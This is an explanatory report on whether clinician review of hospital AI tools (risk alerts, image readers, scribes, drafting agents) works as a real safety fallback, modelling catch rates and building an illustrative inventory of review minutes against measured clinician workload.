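# Designing a clinician's attention budget so that human review remains a real fallback for AI in hospitals

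## What human review is meant to do in hospital AI, and how it fails

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients are getting worse, to read scans, and to draft clinical notes and replies to patients. Human review, also called "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop", means that a doctor, nurse or other qualified person checks the software's output and can change or reject it. Hospitals often give this review as the reason a system that makes mistakes is still safe to use, but that reason holds only where the clinician is in a position to catch the mistakes.

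*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, describes a routine thyroid examination. An endocrinologist looks at a nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may go through a biopsy and further care that she didn't need. The doctor can instead override the tool. An override is a decision, right or wrong, to dismiss or act against an AI output. The doctor then has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify leaving out the biopsy. If the tool was right, the cancer goes untreated for longer and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

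This is close to the best case for review, since a specialist is in the room and has already formed an independent opinion. Even so, overriding a false alarm takes the doctor minutes and brings legal exposure, while accepting it has little effect on the doctor that day and leaves the patient to bear the consequences. A hospital that relies on overrides therefore needs its clinicians to repeatedly choose the option that is harder for them, on busy days.

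### Four kinds of system, and when a person looks

Risk alert software reads vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's record and estimates the chance that the patient has, or will soon have, a condition such as sepsis. When this score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to a nurse or doctor. People review the score only after an alert, so when a sick patient's score wrongly stays low, nobody is prompted to look. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that hospitals often develop emergency-department risk scores themselves and that these are frequently unregulated, so there may be no outside check on how many patients a score misses.

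Image-reading tools mark suspect areas on a scan or write a draft report. Review of their output usually comes before the action. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, radiologists mostly check and edit the output before it enters the official record. By contrast, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate MRI tool that handles clear cases and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. This is review on an alarm, though users can also refer a scan that looks wrong to them. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes an Oxipit product that reports normal chest X-rays on its own and takes them off the radiologists' worklist, while people audit a sample afterwards. Hardian, a consultancy that has Oxipit as a client, praises the product but gives no figure for missed findings.

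Drafting tools write text for clinicians to use. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and writes a note, while other tools summarise a long record or propose a reply to a patient's message. The clinician has to sign the note or send the reply, so review comes before the action. Raj Ratwani, who directs a centre for human factors research at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) that his organisation's evaluations of scribes found several errors in each patient encounter, both omissions and additions. Summaries don't require a signature, and the clinician can act on one without checking the original record.

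Agents are AI systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, which in a hospital could include ordering a blood test or changing a drug dose. The technology does not determine when a person reviews those steps. An order can wait for a doctor's signature, go through at once and be reviewed later, or stop only if it breaks a preset rule. The choice matters more than it does for a draft, because a doctor who finds a wrong drug order an hour later can cancel the next dose but cannot undo the one already given. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight across several industries, warns that greater agency in AI systems can produce new kinds of anomaly and so new risks.

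These arrangements can be sorted using the same framework, in which Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate monitoring joined to intervention and separate real-time from systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is providing real-time oversight, while someone who tracks a system's results over days or weeks and has it retrained when they get worse is providing systemic oversight. Checking a sample of old chest X-rays is mostly systemic. It protects later patients, but it can help a patient in the sample only if the auditor reviews the X-ray before the missed finding causes harm.

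### Fallback, attention budget and autonomy

Autonomy is how much an AI system may do before a person approves its work. An AI scribe whose notes must wait for a signature has very little, while a tool that reports normal X-rays on its own has a good deal within a narrow task. Each increase in autonomy removes a point at which someone would have checked the work, so the remaining safeguards matter more.

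The fallback is the person or procedure that protects the patient when an AI output is wrong or missing. Outputs can be missing because software goes down, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes the ability to carry on safely without the system among the requirements for meaningful oversight. A fallback can exist only in a policy document. To be a reachable fallback, a person must be told in time, have time to look, be able to recognise the error and still be able to change the outcome. If the doctor on call is in the operating theatre for two hours when a deterioration alert arrives, the patient has no reachable fallback during that time, even if the policy names that doctor.

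An attention budget is the clinician minutes available for reviewing AI outputs in a given period, and the rules for allocating them. If a doctor has 30 minutes for review in a shift and each output takes two minutes, the doctor can check 15. Any others go unchecked or take time away from patients. Since every tool draws on the same minutes, a hospital can exceed the budget without any one purchase looking unreasonable. Hardian makes this point about workflows that use several narrow tools, each with its own biases and limits for the clinician to remember. Duke Health has more than 100 algorithms under its governance programme, according to Healthcare Innovation, although no single clinician would encounter all of them.

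### How an error gets caught

Suppose an AI output is wrong. A clinician stops it from reaching the patient only by seeing the output, having time to check it, recognising the error and acting soon enough to matter. Failure at any step lets the error through, so the chance of a catch is a product:

chance of a catch = P(sees it) × P(has time, given that) × P(recognises the error, given both) × P(acts soon enough, given all three)

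Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying the chances gives the exact catch rate even if the steps are not independent. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct before the errors affect the patient.

In a hypothetical hospital, clinicians see 90 of every 100 wrong AI outputs. They have time to check 72 of these, recognise the error in about 43, and act soon enough on about 39. The success rates of the four steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. None looks alarming alone, but their product is about 0.39, so about 61 of the 100 errors get past review.

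From the starting point of 39, the hospital gains different amounts depending on which step it improves.

| Step improved (illustrative) | Starting chance | Errors caught per 100 if the chance rises by 0.1 | Errors caught per 100 if it rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician sees the output | 0.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Clinician has time to check | 0.8 | 44 | 49 |
| Clinician recognises the error | 0.6 | 45 | 65 |
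| Clinician acts soon enough | 0.9 | 43 | 43 |

Improving recognition helps most because it is the weakest step. The steps' success rates multiply, so a fixed increase in one rate raises the share of errors caught by that increase times all the other rates. The product of the other rates is largest when the step being improved is the weakest. If recognition stayed at 0.6, clinicians would catch only 60 errors in 100 even if the hospital made every other step perfect.

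The table changes one step at a time, which real hospitals can seldom do. Suppose a hospital forces every output onto the clinician's screen, which raises the chance of seeing it to 1.0, but the extra interruptions cut the chance of having time from 0.8 to 0.7. The catch rate then falls slightly, to 0.38. Improving one step can also improve another. An unhurried clinician is likely to notice more, and if the hospital frees enough time to raise the chances of having time and of noticing the error by 0.1 each, the catch rate rises to 0.51. Averages also hide differences between shifts. On a night shift when the chance of having time is 0.4, the same staff catch 19 errors in 100.

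When a patient's risk score wrongly stays low, the first figure is close to zero, so the whole product is too, however skilled the staff. Review triggered by an alert can catch false alarms, but to catch missed cases, a hospital also needs a check that does not depend on the alert, such as ordinary nursing observations.

Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a similar list from a commentary in npj Digital Medicine by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They ask that clinicians understand the system, have time to judge its output, have the authority to contest its advice and be able to intervene in practice. Authority belongs to the last step of the multiplication, because a nurse who recognises a wrong recommendation but is not allowed to stop it changes nothing. The list leaves out the step of seeing the output at all. That matters little for a draft waiting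 on a signature, but when an alert goes to the phone of someone who has gone home, the outcome depends on whether they see it.

### Can review bear the weight?

Regulators rely heavily on human review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to Toro-Tobon and colleagues. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. FDA guidance, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), says clinicians should have enough information to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment".

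There are good reasons to have clinicians review AI output. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2026) describes the underlying presumption that the clinician in the room knows the patient and the hospital in a way that a national regulator cannot. The Regulatory Review retells his example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the original hospital's environment instead of signs of disease. Testing at the first hospital would not have revealed the problem, so someone at another hospital had to notice it. Patients want human oversight too. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI.

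Price agrees that AI needs a check but doubts that individual clinicians can provide it, since most lack the training and time to evaluate an AI system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably correct complex software. They also object that the arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote a viewpoint in JAMA Health Forum, speaks in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) of an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians.

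In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in The Lancet, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call human review a largely symbolic safeguard, for three reasons. Clinicians lack the time and freedom to question an output, especially in poorer countries, where one clinician may care for a very large number of patients. AI can also spread existing inequities on a scale that no single practitioner could. Finally, a lone reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, is badly placed to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. More review time would not solve the last two problems, because a doctor sees one patient at a time and a pattern across thousands shows up only in pooled data. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to rest with the organisations that design and deploy them.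 They also want clinicians to treat AI as one input to a deliberation.

In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in JAMA, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that watchfulness is unreliable in people generally, so a safety plan should not rest on it. Accurate software can make this worse. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health-care quality, describes how people who monitor a system that rarely errs become less alert and miss the few errors it does make. Ratwani reports simulations in which 75% of physicians missed an error in an AI-drafted message. If the invented hospital's recognition figure were 0.25 instead of 0.6, its catch rate would be 16%. Adler-Milstein and colleagues propose design strategies to make human vigilance work better, and do not conclude that hospitals should give up on review.

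People who run hospital technology have similar doubts, partly because of staffing. At an April 2026 conference panel, reported in *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that his organisation had treated the human in the loop as a bulwark, but that people are terrible at watching over algorithms and "there are not enough humans". Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care said that a human check on everything is neither feasible nor always necessary, because physicians increasingly trust AI and will not verify every summary and citation. Before launching a tool for reading heart ultrasounds, Stanford estimates how many more cardiologists it would require. These are executives' judgements, given without measurements, and they partly concern a different shortage, in which hospitals lack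 the capacity to act on AI findings that may well be right. Adusumalli's example was the wait for a heart ultrasound and then for an appointment after an AI tool has flagged a patient. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia used AI to search a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions, and its team was too small to handle the volume of findings.

The criticisms so far are that review lacks time, staff, training or good design. Other critics say that it does harm. Venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Neal Khosla, who heads a health technology company, and oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel made this case in a JAMA essay on 14 August 2026. They expect that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, having people correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted in Medical Economics. Practising physicians sharply disagree, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI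 advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Some evidence supports the essay. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, acknowledges that AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that the studies showing this do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many of the participants had never used an advanced generative system.

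Simple arithmetic shows when the essay's claim would be true. Suppose the invented hospital's tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 39% of the errors correct about 19. If they also wrongly overrule 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they introduce 19 new errors, and if both kinds of error do equal harm, the review achieves nothing. If the tool improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewers correct about 4, and wrongly overruling just 0.4% of the correct outputs cancels the benefit. So doctors who reduce the errors of a mediocre tool can add to those of an excellent one. The essay's argument rests mostly on its condition that the AI be consistently better, and a hospital cannot assume this of a product that nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients, even if, like the pneumonia algorithm, it looked excellent where it was built.

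Aviation's experience suggests that better support can make human review more effective. When autopilots turned pilots into monitors in the 1970s and 1980s, the change at first led to new errors, according to AHRQ, including missed warnings, over-trust and the loss of manual skill. Airlines and manufacturers then reduced these problems through research, redesign and training. But a pilot watches one aircraft, whereas a ward doctor may receive outputs about dozens of patients while treating another. For the near term, Price recommends giving clinicians clear and limited review duties, with training and continuing support, which suits those conditions. For the longer term, he would have the FDA require evidence of how a system performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and have experts audit random samples once it is in use.

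## Count the outputs that need review and the minutes each one takes

To judge whether clinicians have time for review, a hospital needs to know the total amount of review its AI systems require. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) describes how tools from different vendors in the same electronic health record can produce overlapping alerts, conflicting recommendations and duplicate documentation.

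### The inventory

The hospital first lists every AI system it uses. For each one, it records how many outputs the system produces a day, who receives them, what share need review, how long each review takes, how soon it must happen, and what harm a wrong output could do.

The number of outputs should come from the system's logs and should count each delivery separately. If an alert goes to a nurse and a doctor and both open the record, that counts as two reviews. The recipient matters because staff in one profession can't easily do another's reviews. For example, a radiologist with a quiet afternoon can't take over a ward's discharge summaries. If the total is too large, the hospital needs to know each output's deadline and possible harm to decide what can wait, but neither changes the total.

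The share of outputs that need review is 100% unless a hospital can sort them without having clinicians read them all. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital judged 292 AI-written summaries without knowing who or what had written them. Both reviewers trusted 249 of these (85.3%), and the other 43 received only partial trust or none. The hospital couldn't use 15% as the share needing review, because clinicians had to read all 292 summaries to find the 43 doubtful ones.

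The invented hospital has 400 inpatients and three AI systems. Every figure in its inventory is illustrative.

| System (illustrative) | Outputs a day | Who receives them | Share reviewed | Minutes per review | Deadline | Harm if wrong | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 45.6 | Clinician covering the ward | 100% | 10 | Soon after the alert | Unneeded tests or treatment | 456 |
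| Drafted discharge summaries | 60 | Discharging doctor | 100% | 4 | Before the patient leaves | Wrong medicines or missed follow-up at home | 240 |
| Routine blood-test orders from an agent | 120 | Ward doctor | 100% | 1 | Before staff take the blood | An unneeded test, or the wrong one | 120 |
| Total | 225.6 | | | | | | 816 |

The number of alerts is a daily average that depends on the risk score the hospital has chosen as the threshold for sending an alert. Patients the software misses produce no alert, so they aren't in the inventory.

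### From the inventory to a review load

Review load is the number of minutes of clinician work that AI outputs demand in a given period:

review load = sum over all systems of (outputs × share reviewed × minutes per review) + cost of returning to interrupted tasks

Review at the invented hospital takes 45.6 × 10 + 60 × 4 + 120 × 1 = 816 minutes, or 13.6 hours of clinician time, every day. Alerts make up a fifth of the outputs but 56% of the minutes, while blood-test orders make up more than half of the outputs and 15% of the minutes. An alert takes ten minutes to review and an order takes one, so preventing one alert frees as much time as dropping the review of ten orders.

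The 816 minutes don't include the time staff need to resume interrupted tasks. When an alert stops a nurse who is preparing a drug, she has to review it and then find her place again. The hospital can estimate this extra time by multiplying the number of interruptions by the minutes each return takes. If every alert interrupts someone and each return takes two minutes, the load rises by 91 minutes to 907. The two minutes are a guess, and a hospital would have to measure the real figure on its own wards. Drafts that wait in a queue add less time because the doctor can open them between other tasks.

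The budget should use the mean minutes per review, although many studies report the median. If nine reviews take one minute each and the tenth takes 11 because the record is confusing, the total is 20 minutes, but multiplying the median by ten gives only 10. Review times are often skewed this way, so a budget based on medians will usually be too small.

### Reading a draft and checking it

Review time means the minutes one clinician needs to check one output against the patient or the record, though most studies have timed something narrower. A doctor can read a 200-word note in under a minute, but she may have to open the medication chart and the last clinic letter to check that the dose is right.

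*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* puts the time to read 248 AI-written notes at 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds a note, calculated from the word count and an average reading speed rather than by timing the doctors. The doctors also added 18,140 words to the notes, which would take another 1.4 minutes per note at the study's assumed typing speed of 52 words a minute. Neither figure includes time for looking anything up. By contrast, clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated primary care record, with a range from under 90 seconds to 20 minutes. A reviewer who doesn't know the patient would need roughly that long to check a summary completely.

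Some early measurements come from replies to patients' messages. UC San Diego Health introduced AI-drafted replies in 2023, and *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians, 52 of whom had volunteered to receive the drafts. With drafts, reading time rose by 21.8%, the time spent replying didn't change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer. The increase in reading time was small in absolute terms, with the median rising from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that received drafts first. The study timed reading from when a physician selected the message to the click that began a reply. If a physician left to look up a test result and then selected the message again, the timing restarted, so the study measured reading time but provides little evidence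 about checking time.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a later study, found a similar exchange of writing time for reading time. Clinicians who began with a blank reply took a median of 34 seconds before they started writing and 88 seconds to write. Those who kept at least a tenth of the AI's text took 53 seconds and 74 seconds. They spent 19 seconds more on reading and 14 fewer on writing, and the total time did not differ significantly. Clinicians who threw away most of the draft took longer than those who began with a blank reply on both steps, at 54 seconds and 100 seconds. These comparisons may partly reflect which messages suited a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and describes the measured time savings as inconsistent. Nearly all drafts in live use needed edits, although many clinicians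 felt less burdened.

AI scribes reduce typing but may add time for review. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine Ontario physicians in simulated consultations at a Toronto hospital and coded their actions second by second. Typing and handwriting fell from 329 to 100 seconds per consultation, but the resulting headline saving of 69% leaves out reading. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. Murray and colleagues suggest that reviewing and editing could explain it. The consultation as a whole was not significantly shorter.

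A study of real consultations in Singapore found a similar result. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) used in-room observers to time 169 consultations by nine experienced users. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without, but total time per patient did not change significantly. The 4.5 minutes include reviewing, editing and copying the note into the record, along with the doctor's other computer work, and the observers did not time these separately. *For the record*, a narrative review of scribes, notes that measures of editing burden are uncommon. It cites a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulation, but the match with the Singapore figure is a coincidence.

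Studies of record logs cover many more consultations but can't show what clinicians were doing on the screen. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, on-shift documentation was 73 seconds shorter per patient with a scribe, but total time in the record was only 57 seconds shorter, and doctors spent 9 seconds more on notes after their shift. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, in which scribe users saved 16.0 minutes on documentation but only 13.4 minutes of total time in the record for every eight scheduled hours. In both studies, clinicians seem to have spent some of the time they saved on notes elsewhere in the record. Checking could explain this, although the gap in Rotenstein's study is small enough to be due to chance.

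The best available figures for AI summaries of hospital stays come from a randomised trial in Kyoto. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 doctors prepared discharge documents for six simulated eye patients. Doctors who edited AI drafts took 59 seconds less per discharge summary and 53 seconds more per referral letter than those who wrote from scratch, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial's estimates imply about 6.4 minutes for an AI-drafted summary and 3.7 for an AI-drafted referral. Every doctor wrote the summary first, so the summary figure includes most of the time spent getting to know the patient's record. Expert raters gave the edited summaries 7.8 out of 10, against 6.9 for summaries written from scratch and 6.0 for unedited drafts. Editing therefore improved the drafts, though the trial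 didn't record how much of each draft the doctors checked.

Other figures for summaries are less useful for planning. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), residents at NYU had 10 minutes to read a record and 3 minutes to edit the summary, and they changed 31.5% of the AI's text within that limit. The limits were meant to imitate time pressure, so they don't show how much time the task needs. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median time to write a short discharge note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds with an AI draft. In 32 seconds, a doctor can read a short note and correct a phrase but can hardly look anything up.

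Some summaries help clinicians read a record and never need a signature. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, the time 17 clinicians spent reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds after the tool was introduced. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found no significant time saving, yet 87.5% of the physicians said the summaries would make them faster. Clinicians' estimates of the time they save are therefore a poor source for the inventory.

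### What Gong, Bang and Lee found

There is much less evidence on image reading. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) includes a study of 91 cases from a German hospital that introduced AI software to mark suspect areas on prostate MRI scans. Reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Radiologists would have read the scans anyway, so a hospital that already sets aside time for normal reading should enter only the extra 7.4 minutes in its inventory. A before-and-after comparison in one department is thin evidence, and the paper also links the longer times to complex cases.

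Their systematic review and meta-analysis covers 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals in seven countries and mainly examines how demanding the work felt. Most of the studies used the NASA Task Load Index or a variant of it, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and effort.

Thirteen of the studies tested scribes, and the results mostly favoured them. Effort, time pressure and work exhaustion were lower with a scribe, and the odds of burnout were about half as high (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). The pooled reduction in documentation time was not statistically significant. Each pooled result rests on only two or three studies, most participants were volunteers and early adopters, and two commercial products dominate the research. Gong and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect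 in a new setting would probably fall. For burnout it runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply or rise at a hospital that buys a scribe.

Results for imaging and decision support were mixed, and Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. After a children's emergency department introduced an AI sepsis alert, perceived workload rose from 43 to 57. Perceived workload was lower with a tool for massive blood transfusion (57.1) than with a paper protocol (64.5). The review is inconsistent about a third tool, an app for paediatric guidelines. Its table of studies shows mental demand falling by almost half, but Gong and colleagues write in the discussion that the app didn't lower mental workload.

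None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of verification burden, Gong and colleagues' term for the mental effort of reviewing AI outputs and reconciling them with one's own judgement. Scribe users may feel relieved because they type less, because checking is easy, or because they check very little, and the questionnaires can't distinguish between these explanations. Perceived workload and time also don't always change in the same direction. In one of the included studies, physicians who received message drafts from GPT-4 rated their task load at 47.3, down from 61.3 five weeks earlier, whereas Tai-Seale and colleagues found that reading took longer with drafts. A lower workload score is good for staff, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many minutes to put in the inventory.

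### Why writing time comes back as checking time

A doctor who writes a discharge summary looks up the facts and types them. A draft removes most of the typing. It removes the looking-up only if the doctor takes the draft on trust, and the hospital has asked for a review because it doesn't want her to. With a draft, her time is therefore:

time per draft = time to check it + time to correct it

A better draft needs fewer corrections, but the doctor still has to check every statement, because she can't know in advance which are correct. Suppose a summary takes her six minutes to write, three for looking things up and three for typing. If she checks a draft as carefully as she would have looked things up, even a perfect one takes her three minutes. She can go faster only if the facts become easier to find or she skips some checks.

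*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports this limit in a pilot with three physicians and 24 cases. Good drafts didn't shorten the review because the physicians still had to verify everything, which the paper calls an "accountability paradox". To make checking easier, the pilot's software placed each section of text next to a chart of the data behind it and marked gaps in the data. After the NYU study, Small and colleagues worked with the record vendor Epic to add citations that link facts in a summary to the clinical notes. Both changes should reduce checking time, but a hospital would have to measure by how much.

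Unlike scribes, alerts often don't replace an earlier task. Modi describes a clinician who already knows that a patient is at high risk but still has to look at the data behind the alert, acknowledge it and record whether she agrees. Checking a scribe's note also takes time, but the scribe saves her some typing. This may partly explain why the sepsis alert raised perceived workload while scribes lowered it, although the studies are too different to compare directly.

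Review time may fall because the links to the record work well, or because reviewers have stopped opening the record. To tell which has happened, the hospital also needs to know how many errors reviewers catch.

### How firm are the 816 minutes?

The invented hospital allows four minutes for a discharge summary, but the Kyoto trial suggests about 6.4. At that rate, the 60 summaries would take about 387 minutes instead of 240, and the total load would be 963 minutes. The Kyoto doctors had never met their patients, though, and a doctor who has looked after someone all week has less to look up. Review during weekend cover can take longer than in Kyoto. If a doctor new to the patients spent 7 minutes 8 seconds reading each record on top of the four minutes, the summaries would take 668 minutes and the total would reach 1,244 minutes.

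The figure of ten minutes per alert matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The sepsis study that Gong and colleagues include measured how demanding the work felt but did not report a time per alert. Each extra minute per alert adds 45.6 minutes to the daily load, so at 15 minutes per alert the load would be 1,044 minutes. The load is also sensitive to the time spent on blood-test orders, because there are so many that a second minute on each would add two hours a day.

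A hospital can replace these assumptions by timing its own reviews. Tan and colleagues used observers because record logs can count time when a note is open but the doctor is doing something else. An observer can start a stopwatch when the clinician opens an output, stop it when she has made and recorded a decision, and note whether she looked at the patient or the record in between. If she looked at neither, the result is a reading time, and the hospital should record those times separately. It should also time some reviews on shifts with enough staff, because clinicians on an overloaded shift may spend much less time on a review than it needs.

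## Measure how much time and attention clinicians have for review

The invented hospital's AI systems require 816 minutes of review a day. Whether that is too much depends on how much time its clinicians can spare, which rotas don't show. A hospital can estimate this by watching clinicians at work, adding up the activity in its record system's logs, or asking clinicians how heavy their workload feels, but each method misses something that matters for review.

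### Watching, logging and asking

An observer who follows a doctor through a shift can record the conversations, phone calls and walking that leave no trace in a computer. In *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), one observer shadowed 20 emergency physicians at a Los Angeles hospital for a shift each and tapped a tablet whenever they changed task. To protect patients' privacy, the observer stayed outside their rooms, so the study counts all time in a room as direct care, even if the doctor was typing there. When a doctor used the computer while talking on the phone, the observer had to judge which task had most of the doctor's attention. This method is also slow, since the 20 shifts took 150 hours to observe. And people may behave differently when watched, as *EHR-derived cognitive load is associated with guideline-concordant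 statin initiation in primary care* warns, so a doctor who knows that someone is timing her checks may check more carefully than usual.

Record-system logs cost less to collect and cover every shift, including nights. They record who took each action and when. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* matched these actions to nurses' clock-in and clock-out times to calculate the workload for each shift. It also counted how often a nurse switched between patients' records, as a rough sign of mental effort. But *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity* points out that logs miss work done outside the record and don't show the quality of care.

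Log totals also depend on how long a pause the analyst allows before treating the user as inactive. Henreid and colleagues, who used logs to measure work after the shift, allowed one minute. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* allowed five. If a doctor opens an AI-drafted summary, reads it for three minutes without clicking, and signs, the one-minute rule counts none of that time and the five-minute rule counts all of it. A short limit therefore tends to leave out careful reading, while a long one includes more idle time.

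Questionnaires can pick up strain that doesn't show in observation or logs, but people differ greatly in how they answer. Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues (2026), in *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, asked five intensive care physicians at a German university hospital to rate their fatigue, sleepiness and mood three times a shift. On a fatigue scale from 10 to 50, one consultant averaged 30.6 in the evening and another 10.8. Stable differences between the physicians explained 92% of the variation in fatigue scores. A hospital that surveys one group of doctors before it introduces an AI system and a different group afterwards could easily mistake a change of staff for a change in workload. It should compare each doctor's answers with her own earlier ones.

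### How full the shifts already are

The emergency physicians in Los Angeles spent a median of 34.1% of their shift on the computer and 26.9% with patients. Talking to staff took another 15.9% and phone calls 9.5%. Personal time, including meals and toilet breaks, took about 17 minutes a shift, and walking, waiting and other small tasks took 24 minutes. If an AI system had required half an hour of review per shift from each of these doctors, they would have had to take that time from something they were already doing.

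After the shift, doctors spent a median of 1.3 more hours in the record. Henreid and colleagues add this to the computer work done during the shift and get a median of 29.8 computer minutes per scheduled hour. Only about 20 of those minutes fell during the shift. A hospital that treated the 29.8 minutes as time available for AI review would be counting after-shift work as capacity, along with minutes that doctors already spend on notes, orders and results.

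The observations date from 2019 and cover only day shifts. The department had up to six emergency physicians on duty at peak hours and three overnight, so one long resuscitation at night occupies a third of the physicians on duty.

Hieber and colleagues recorded 17,953 decisions in 456 hours of intensive care, about 39 an hour. Nearly 90% were small, such as stopping a medicine in routine circumstances. The count covers only five physicians on day shifts in one unit, and the team classified the decisions with an unvalidated scale, so other hospitals shouldn't use the rate as a norm. Still, in a unit like this one, a request to approve an AI-generated order would arrive among dozens of other small decisions.

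Those decisions came in clusters, with the most in the first half hour of the shift, when the physicians went through every patient at the morning handover. An hourly average would hide this peak. A hospital that released its overnight AI drafts at seven in the morning would add review work when physicians already had the most decisions to make.

Shifts with a higher decision rate ended with greater fatigue, although average fatigue scores hardly rose between morning and evening. Mood scores were worst on shifts with few, evenly spaced decisions, but there were only five such shifts, and the difference from busy shifts disappeared in one of the study's checks. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor on a quiet shift is in good condition to review.

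### Interruptions, nights and patient load

Review time is less useful when the reviewer is often interrupted. Doctors in one emergency department faced 6.6 interruptions an hour, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites an average of 9.7 an hour for emergency physicians. *Nurses' Work Interruptions and Responses* cites research that found rates from 0.4 to 13.9 an hour for nurses.

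Suppose interruptions reached the invented hospital's reviewers at random, 6.6 times an hour. The chance of finishing a review without one would be:

chance of no interruption = e^(−interruptions per hour × minutes of review ÷ 60)

The chance of finishing a ten-minute alert review without interruption is e^(−1.1), or about 33%. For a four-minute discharge summary, it is 64%. At 9.7 interruptions an hour, only about 20% of alert reviews would go uninterrupted. Real interruptions aren't random, and staff can hold some of them back, but longer reviews will always be more likely to be interrupted.

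Patient Safety Learning reports that interrupted doctors appeared to shorten their tasks, and that they returned to many of them late or not at all. A review cut short by an interruption may therefore look efficient in a log. If the doctor signs before she finishes checking, nothing prompts her to return.

The evidence that interruptions cause errors is mixed. In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue* (Westbrook, Raban and colleagues, 2018), researchers shadowed 36 emergency physicians for 120 hours. A pharmacist who didn't know the physicians' status checked their medication orders (Patient Safety Solutions, *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*). Interruptions, multitasking and poor sleep were all associated with higher rates of prescribing errors. *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks* also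 found that more interruptions were associated with more errors and near errors, although nurses could correct 68% of the errors themselves.

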